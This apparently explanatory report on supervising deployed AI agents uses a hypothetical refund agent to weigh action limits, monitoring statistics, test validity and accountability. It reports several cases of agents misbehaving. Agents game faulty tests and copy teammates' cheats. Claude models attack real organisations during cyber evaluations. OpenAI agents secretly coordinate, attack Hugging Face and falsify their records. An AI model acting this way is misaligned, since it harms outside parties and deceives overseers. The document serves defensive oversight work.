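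The criticism is right about thresholds based on time or volume. If the retailer reviewed the refund agent's work after every 500 calls, the agent could make many bad payments between reviews. But according to PPC Land, the profile also calls for human approval of external communications, mandatory review when an agent attempts something high-risk, and checks on an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. These controls limit what may happen next, as the critique recommends. Counting calls is still useful alongside them because it can prompt someone to look at a long series of steps that each seemed harmless.

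The harness can pause before any tool call, even if the run looks continuous to a user, and the critique's own approval gates depend on this. Its claim that agents do not work in discrete steps that allow for checkpoints is therefore also exaggerated.

Its argument about shutdown is stronger. An agent may already have given tasks and credentials to other agents, and stopping the first agent does not stop the others. PPC Land describes provisions for secure delegation, partial shutdown and preventing agents from evading shutdown, but nothing specific about recalling work that an agent has already handed over. Requiring a way to do this would improve the profile. The critique is less convincing as an argument for its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, because it offers no evidence that those controls work better in practice.

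### The costs of limits

Limits slow work down. A customer who claims $250 on a Saturday evening may have to wait until Monday for approval, and holding all payments overnight would delay every honest customer to catch a few mistakes. Rules also produce false alarms. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and the checks wrongly block 1% of them, ten honest customers a day have to wait for a member of staff. Annoying those customers may hurt the retailer more than two wrong payments a day would.

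A cautious organisation may respond to each incident by requiring approval for another action. This can make approvals less effective by increasing approval fatigue. The retailer would do better to use automatic limits wherever a rule is enough, and save approvals for cases where a person could learn something by looking.

Some bad actions also satisfy every rule, such as the $150 payment to a fraudster that would pass Shajari's check. The retailer can accept some of this fraud as a cost of business because the limits keep each loss small. But no rollback can reverse a leak of personal data, so the retailer has to keep unnecessary data out of the agent's reach instead.

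Limits on actions work least well when the harm comes from an agent failing to act. If the refund agent misreads dates and rejects valid claims as too late, the software has no payment to check, and the total paid out falls. The retailer can easily reverse a wrong refusal it knows about, but some customers will give up without complaining. To find these errors, the retailer would need to include refused claims in its daily sample, and perhaps set a minimum for daily refunds as well as a maximum.

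## Whether tests before deployment predict behaviour in use

Limits on each action are partly a precaution against misleading tests. If the refund agent reliably behaved in use as it had in its tests, the retailer could approve it once and mostly leave it alone. How far the retailer can rely on the tests depends on what they measured and whether the conditions in use still match those in the tests.

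### What a good test establishes

If the refund agent pays twice for one kettle in a realistic test, that single result is enough to show that this can happen. Tests are also good at confirming fixed limits, such as the payment system's refusal of a $201 refund.

Estimating a low error rate takes many test cases. Suppose one agent makes a mistake in one case in a thousand and another in one case in ten thousand. Both would probably get a perfect score on 200 test cases. At 2,000 cases a day, though, the first would average two mistakes a day and the second would average one every five days. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the general point that models with comparable safety test scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in how many failures to expect at the volume of real use.

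If the refund agent made no errors on 3,000 test cases, that would be good evidence that its error rate is below one in a thousand, but only for the agent as tested and on similar cases. El Filali and Bedar count the prompt format, the model's settings and the surrounding software as part of what a test measures, so changing any of them weakens the evidence.

Tests are more dependable for comparing two versions of an agent. If the test cases include too few angry customers, both versions will probably look better than they should, but a new version that makes three times as many mistakes on the same cases is still a bad sign.

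### When the model changes

The best-known early evidence that a model's behaviour can change after release is a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, which measured how their behaviour shifted between March and June 2023. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) uses the study as an example of a silent update, since OpenAI had not been transparent about what it changed.

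In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have since tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in live use of ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. The rates often changed more while one model was in service than when a new model replaced it. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also edited the standing instructions during these periods, so the model may not explain the variation. This variation still matters to deployers, because a supplier's edits to instructions can make test results out of date just as a new model can.

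A deployer can avoid some of this by using a fixed version. OpenAI lets API customers choose a particular snapshot of a model, and researchers use these snapshots to keep their experiments consistent. Developers eventually retire old models, however, so the deployer will still have to test a newer version later.

The software around a model can also change while the model stays the same. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, starting on 14 August, new sessions on several plans would use an automated check instead of asking users to approve individual actions. Users who had already chosen a setting could keep it, and Anthropic gave large business customers longer to prepare. But a small company that had relied on the old default, and had approved Claude Code on the assumption that a person would check each command, had one week to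 reconsider that approval.

### When agents see one another's work

Other agents' actions may also change how an agent behaves, even when its model stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting every model session that submitted work and counting agents again in each round. Vaid used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

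Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular ones, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

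Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

The instructions also mattered. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. A manager could easily add such a sentence to a prompt without thinking that the change needed a new test.

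Several remedies helped, but none was reliable once agents had seen an accepted cheat:

| What Vaid tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | Cheating fell from 96% to 68% |
| Had an AI reviewer check each submission | It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated |
| Had an honest agent warn the team about a cheat with no label | 20% cheated |
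| Gave the same warning about an accepted cheat | 82% cheated |
| Gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record | 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, but none of it was marked as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so cheating did not become a lasting habit in these networks.

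The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In another study, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't show that Claude models are safe in general.

The business use closest to these experiments is a team of coding agents that share a code repository and rely on automatic tests, some of which are bound to be wrong. Every task in the experiments was a programming problem, and honest work could never pass the faulty test, whereas most real tasks have an honest way to succeed. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

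The refund agent's situation would be closer to these conditions if several copies shared case notes and the software counted every case closed within ten minutes as a success. An agent without enough time to check a claim might then find notes showing that other copies had paid refunds without asking for a photograph. Vaid's results don't establish that the agent would do the same. The retailer could find out by adding a few such notes to the test, since testing each agent alone would miss the problem.

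### When the test setting is misleading

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

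| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account |
| An internal research model | Treated the internet as a replica and broke into an outside system, but stopped after concluding that its target was real |
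| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried and failed to abandon the task, then broke into an unrelated system |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on those statements. When researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly called the evidence real after only 1% of its actions.

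Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged the possibility of harm more often but was about as likely to continue. It stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no sign that they had pursued other goals or tried to hide what they did.

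Anthropic also found faults in the tests. It believes properly isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents. None of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack, and a configuration error in Anthropic's software had disabled Opus 4.6's command for giving up. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a task with no permitted solution in an environment that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real.

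The tests before release had also failed to show how much a change in training mattered. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, and trained the second without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned.

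In another experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so the figures may not apply to routine work. Still, if the refund agent sometimes takes 80 steps to settle a dispute, the retailer should test it on disputes of that length as well as on five-step ones.

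Anthropic has since added a simulated version of the hacking task to its tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real use, because the automated tester deliberately tried to provoke harm, and the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. A model will look too dangerous in a test if it is more reckless in simulations, or too safe if it behaves better when it detects a test, and a tester may not know which error is larger.

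Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the released products have extra safeguards. But a retailer could make the same set-up mistake by leaving a live payment credential in a test environment, so that refunds to imaginary customers cost real money. The retailer should give the test agent credentials that the live system rejects, and confirm this before the test begins. It should also use realistic cases, since a customer name like "Test User 7" could affect the agent's behaviour.

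### When people grant more autonomy

Those who approve an agent for deployment often assume that people will supervise it in a certain way, but supervision can change as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code let it work without approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it.

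Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That can be sensible for a coding agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but it works less well for an agent that sends emails, because the interruption may come after the email has been sent.

The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from about 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. An organisation that tracked only the typical turn would have missed this change.

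The data come from one company's product, which people use mainly for programming, where they can often check a result by running it. The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such keen users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, which would weaken the comparison.

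The study also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. But Claude classified the actions using only the contents of each request, which did not show what happened elsewhere or whether the action was part of a test.

People can also change what they use an agent for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions over seven months. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, including releasing and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. By April 2026, a test based on sessions from October 2025 would have given too much weight to bug fixes. The agent also took about 12 actions per instruction from people who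 seemed expert in the task, compared with five from novices, so a test with inexperienced users might involve much less independent work by the agent than real use.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers' responses about granting coding agents more autonomy included a request for limits, visibility or a way to reverse changes. In practice, people often remove limits for little benefit. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

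Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers whose own work is at risk may be more careful.

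The retailer can prepare for less careful supervision by running a test in which a simulated employee approves every larger refund. If the losses are tolerable, the retailer doesn't have to rely on staff reading each request. Otherwise, it needs a limit that works even when staff approve requests without reading them.

### Comparing tests with real use

The most direct way to judge tests is to compare their predictions with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had each new model write the next reply, and used another model to count misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the count on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

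When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of harmful content that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for most of the problems whose frequency changed substantially, which are the ones a deployer most needs to know about.

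The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its search tool as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging because engineers can make test environments more realistic, and some of the team's further results suggest this is possible even for complex work with tools.

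The evidence is weaker for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with agents as for the others. These figures also come from ChatGPT, where most conversations involve far less independent action than a refund agent's work.

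Deployers would need to publish similar comparisons for agents in real jobs to establish how far an approval can be trusted. They would record a predicted failure rate before launch, then measure the rate in use with the same definition of failure, perhaps after one, six and twelve months. They would also have to note any changes to the model, the tools or the supervision. They would need to commit in advance to publishing the results, because otherwise accurate predictions would be more likely to be published than inaccurate ones.

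Relying mainly on approval would be much easier to defend if narrow agents on fixed models usually stayed within a factor of two of their test predictions for a year, and hard to defend if 20-fold errors were common.

The retailer could contribute its own comparison of the 3,000 cases it reviews in a month, at 100 a day, with its 3,000 test cases. If the test found three wrong refunds, reviewers would have to find about ten before the retailer could be fairly confident that the rate in use was higher. Detecting smaller differences would take more months of reviews or data from many retailers.

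## Whether monitoring finds trouble in time

The retailer can use monthly reviews to check how well its tests predicted the refund agent's behaviour. The more urgent purpose of monitoring is to reveal problems while the retailer can still limit the damage. Whether it does so depends on what the retailer records, how much of it people read, and how quickly they respond.

### What monitoring can record

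| Evidence | Example for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Each request to look up an order, send an email or pay | They do not reveal whether the action was right |
| Data read | The customer records the agent opened | It does not reveal what the agent did with them |
| Changes made | Payments and edits, as the payment and order systems recorded them | The record arrives after the change |
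| Stated reasoning | Text the model writes while deciding, such as "the photo shows a crack" | It may not match what led to the decision |
| Outcomes | Complaints, or a "lost" parcel that turns up | They can take weeks, and overpaid customers rarely complain |

Ordinary software monitoring looks for crashes, time-outs and rejected requests, but an agent's worst mistakes often cause none of these. When the refund agent pays a fraudster, the payment system reports a success. An email containing another customer's address arrives normally, and a valid claim that the agent refuses is recorded as a closed case. To catch such failures, somebody has to define what a correct case looks like. For instance, a case should involve only one customer's record, so software can flag a case in which the agent opened forty.

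Comparing records from separate systems also helps find problems. If the agent's log lists 900 refunds and the payment company's log lists 903, three refunds need an explanation.

Some of this evidence is of harm that has already happened, such as wrong refunds and complaints. Early signals appear before most or all of the harm. For example, the agent might ask for fewer photographs, try to pay the same order twice and be blocked, or open more records than usual. These signals are harder to interpret, because a drop in requests for photographs may only mean that customers have started attaching them. It therefore makes sense to look more closely after an early signal and to restrict the agent once harm is confirmed.

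### What 100 reviewed cases a day can detect

If reviewers check 3,000 cases in a month and find no wrong refunds, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, as with 3,000 faultless test cases. At that rate, the agent would issue about two wrong refunds a day, or 60 during the month.

Now suppose that an edit to the prompt raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, while staff still review 100 of the 2,000 daily cases. Over three days they read 300. If p is the chance that any one case is wrong, the chances of finding no wrong refunds, or exactly one, are:

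P(0) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

P(1) = 300 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹

At the new rate, these come to 4.9% and 14.9%. An alarm at one wrong refund therefore catches the rise 95% of the time, and an alarm at two catches it 80% of the time. At the old rate, the chances are 74.1% and 22.2%, so the same alarms would sound for no good reason in 26% and 4% of normal periods. The table adds an alarm at three:

| Wrong refunds in 300 that trigger the alarm | Catches the rise | False alarm in a normal period | False alarms a year |
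|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 26% | About 32 |
| Two | 80% | 4% | Four or five |
| Three | 58% | 0.4% | About one every two years |

During the three days, the agent makes about 60 wrong refunds (2,000 × 1% × 3), which cost $4,800 at $80 each. If the alarm at two misses the rise, it has another 80% chance of catching it in the next period, but by then the agent has made about 120 wrong refunds.

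Setting the alarm at one would be a poor choice here. It would prevent an average of about 12 wrong refunds per real rise, saving a little under $1,000. But after each false alarm, staff would have to approve every refund until reviewers had cleared 600 cases. That would take six days at 33 hours of work a day, and cost about $5,000 at $25 an hour. The calculation would be different if each mistake did more harm than an $80 loss.

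The retailer could also read 300 cases in one day, which would give it the same chance of catching the rise after about 20 wrong refunds instead of 60. The extra reviews would cost about $420 a day, so the $3,200 saved would pay for only about eight days of them. The extra reviews make sense when a rise is especially likely, such as in the week after a model update.

These figures hold only if the sample is random and reviewers recognise every wrong refund in it. If they notice only half of the wrong refunds, an alarm that goes off when they find two catches the rise 44% of the time instead of 80%.

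Fixed periods can also miss errors that fall close together but in different periods. If one period ends on Wednesday, a wrong refund that day and another on Thursday will not trigger an alarm set to go off at two errors. Staff could instead count the errors in the latest 300 cases after every review, but this would pick up more pairs of errors that fell close together by chance, and false alarms would rise to seven or eight a year.

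A cumulative test avoids the gap by keeping a running score. Each wrong refund adds ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001), or about 2.3, because it is ten times as likely at the bad rate as at the normal one. Each correct refund subtracts ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.009. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of correct refunds cannot hide a new problem. If the alarm is set to sound at 3.2, two wrong refunds trigger it if no more than about 155 correct ones come between them. This gives four or five false alarms a year, about the same as fixed periods with an alarm at two. The test detects the rise after a little over two days on average, by which time the agent has made about 45 wrong refunds.

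Newer methods can use more of the data. Banerjee and Raju describe one called prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines software-generated labels with a small set of true labels. The method limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often people check the results. The retailer could have another model judge all 2,000 cases each day and use the 100 that staff review to correct for that model's mistakes.

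### Harms too rare to count

Counting harms in a sample of cases works badly when the harms are rare and severe. Suppose a fault in the check on email addresses makes the refund agent send one customer's details to another in one of every 100,000 cases, or about once every 50 days. Reviewers who read 5% of cases would find the first such email after about 1,000 days on average, by which time the agent would have sent about 20. No statistical method can do much about this, because the sample contains almost no information about the problem.

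The retailer needs event triggers instead, which set off a response after a single occurrence. For the refund agent, they might include:

- an email to an address that is not on the open case
- any attempt to change the $200 limit or turn off logging
- use of the agent's payment credential from outside the harness
- a payment that appears in the payment company's records but not in the agent's log

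Software has to check every case for these events. A blocked attempt should count too, since the next one may succeed. The response can be drastic, such as stopping the agent, because the events should almost never happen. A retailer that stops its agent twice a year over false alarms loses little.

An event can also trigger an investigation. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training or deployment conditions produced it. METR documented dozens of such incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

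A quick trigger does not guarantee a quick response. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so about nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began. There may have been a good reason to wait, but the refund agent would handle about 200 more cases in that time. The retailer could have software pause payments as soon as a trigger fires, and have a person decide whether to restart them.

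### The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left plenty of evidence, but OpenAI did not act on it in time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

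OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but on the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a shared message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. About 1,200 eventually took part, mostly looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. On 11 July, this grew into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing answers. Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

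Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. The outside investigators did not arrive until 29 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so their account does not explain why nobody intervened earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and says that the company has since investigated why its safeguards failed.

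Almost three days before the attack, agents that were supposed to be isolated were sending one another messages. A trigger for any such contact could have stopped the test on the first evening. This is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and somebody would have had to think of checking for contact between them. But the check would only have tested whether an assumption behind the experiment still held, so nobody would have needed to predict an attack on another company. Deployers can write similar checks for their own assumptions.

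The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read those records. Wijk and colleagues found something false in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale. An organisation should therefore store logs where the agent cannot change them, and compare those logs with records from systems the agent does not control.

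Even with good records, working out what happened was hard. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits provided by the company. They still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed every important redaction. A retailer could not afford an investigation like this, so it has good reason to keep its agent's records short and clearly linked to each payment.

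### Records that nobody has read

Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that included an incident from January. Employees found this set in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

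Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others of similar severity. The method suits deployers too, because a fast filter can check every transcript and leave only the flagged ones for a slower reviewer. However, any incident the filter misses will not be reviewed.

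Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in an Anthropic classifier related to chemical and biological risks, which the company discovered only later. It also states that people review about 50 cases a week. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz describes a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources but were not monitored.

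If there are no alerts, the agent may be behaving well or the monitor may be broken. The retailer can test the monitor each week by sending a harmless fake violation through the system, such as an email to a forbidden address that the retailer controls, and confirming that it triggers an alert. It should also compare the list of monitored agents with the list of agents that hold credentials, to find any agents missing from the first.

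### Thresholds for what a model can do

The retailer's thresholds are based on what its agent has done or tried to do. Leading developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model crosses one of these, the developer is supposed to strengthen safeguards or make a new decision about the model, ideally before anyone is harmed. Developers have to use tests, staff surveys and experts' judgement to infer what a model could do, because counting errors is not enough.

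In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey weak because it was small, its questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it was persuaded mainly by evidence that appeared after the model's release, not by the report. It recommended that Anthropic report more early indicators of progress.

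In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. However, a warning loses much of its value if specialists still can't agree months later whether the threshold has been crossed.

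METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer would not approve of. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

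The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

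Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for agreeing is less reassuring than their agreement, because limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. People would then depend more on monitoring whose effectiveness is in doubt. A deployer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the refund agent has never leaked a customer's details because it could read only one record at a time, its clean history is little evidence of what it would do with access to the whole database.

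### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most monitoring relies on what an agent writes and does. Developers can also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, called hidden states. A monitor might turn these numbers into a risk score or into text that a person can read. This could help when an agent's stated reasoning is incomplete or misleading. Monitoring hidden states can also be fast. Banerjee and Raju describe PlugGuard, an add-on that reads them as a language model produces its answer and can flag a risk before the answer is finished.

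Such monitors are best used alongside other evidence. A translation can be wrong, and checking it is hard when nobody has a full account of how the model works. Most deployers can't build one for a model they rent, because they receive only its output. The retailer could ask its supplier whether it runs such a monitor, what the monitor is designed to detect and whether alerts reach the companies using the model. The retailer would still need its own reviews, since the supplier's monitor would not account for a change in the retailer's returns policy.

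### When a measure becomes a target

A measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve the number itself. Suppose the head of customer service gets a bonus for keeping wrong refunds below two in 300. Reviewers may count doubtful refunds as correct, or a manager may edit the prompt so that the agent refuses every difficult claim, which would reduce wrong refunds but also deny honest customers money they are owed. The retailer can make this harder by also measuring wrongful refusals and having somebody outside the department review part of the sample.

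Training can also make a model's stated reasoning weaker evidence. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for putting this kind of grading pressure on its models' reasoning "quite a lot". Deployers cannot see how much of this happened in training, so they should give more weight to what an agent did than to its explanation.

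The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. The people who run an agent know best which numbers are realistic, but they also have to deal with every alarm. At the retailer, customer service could propose the threshold, and the finance or risk department could approve it after seeing how many rises it would miss. Leading developers mostly set their own capability thresholds, and outsiders can check them only as far as the developers allow. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

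Anthropic has also changed its risk thresholds and its commitments. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's revised scaling policy dropped its commitments to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

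Amodei has a point, because an early threshold may measure the wrong thing, and keeping it would waste effort or miss the real danger. None of this shows that Anthropic moved a threshold to avoid the consequences of crossing it. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a threshold or a promised response if the company can revise both, especially when they can't see the evidence.

The retailer will face the same temptation on a smaller scale. Suppose reviewers find two wrong refunds in 300 during a busy week, and a manager argues for raising the alarm threshold from two to three. If the rate of wrong refunds rose to 1%, the chance of catching it would then be 58% instead of 80%. The manager may be right that there are too many false alarms, but the retailer should respond to this alarm before deciding whether to change the threshold. It could require that a new threshold apply only from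 the next period, that someone outside customer service approve it, and that reports show for the next few months whether the old threshold would have triggered an alarm.

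## Who can be accountable for an agent

A rule about when thresholds may change works only if somebody can hold a busy manager to it. Most other safeguards also depend on someone to read an alert, decide it is serious and stop the agent. Naming someone responsible for each risk is easy, but that person may be unable to do any of this.

### What an owner needs

The agent's owner should be a named person rather than a department, because someone must be reachable at any hour. That person needs information, such as the results of the daily reviews, early enough to act on it. They also need the power to restrict or stop the agent without asking someone whose bonus depends on keeping it running. Ignoring a warning must have consequences for them, such as a worse appraisal or the loss of the role.

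An agent can have a name and information, and its harness could let it pause itself. But it has no pay or career to lose, and withdrawing its access protects customers but holds no one accountable. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) concludes that bureaucracies must assign all responsibility for their actions to people. Those people need the freedom to make decisions and a reason to fear punishment.

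*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that rules which describe an agent as deciding or understanding let accountability shift to a subject that doesn't exist. It proposes placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent, and relying on records from the surrounding software instead of the agent's own explanations. The advice about records is sound, but the person who configures an agent may be a junior engineer who typed in a $200 limit that an executive chose. The executive should answer for that choice.

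### Moffatt v. Air Canada

One company has already tried to avoid responsibility for its software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

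In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

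The decision is a limited guide to agents. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that could show thorough tests and daily reviews might have a better defence. Small claims decisions also don't bind other courts, and this chatbot only gave information. Still, the retailer would probably find it even harder to deny responsibility for an agent it had given a payment credential.

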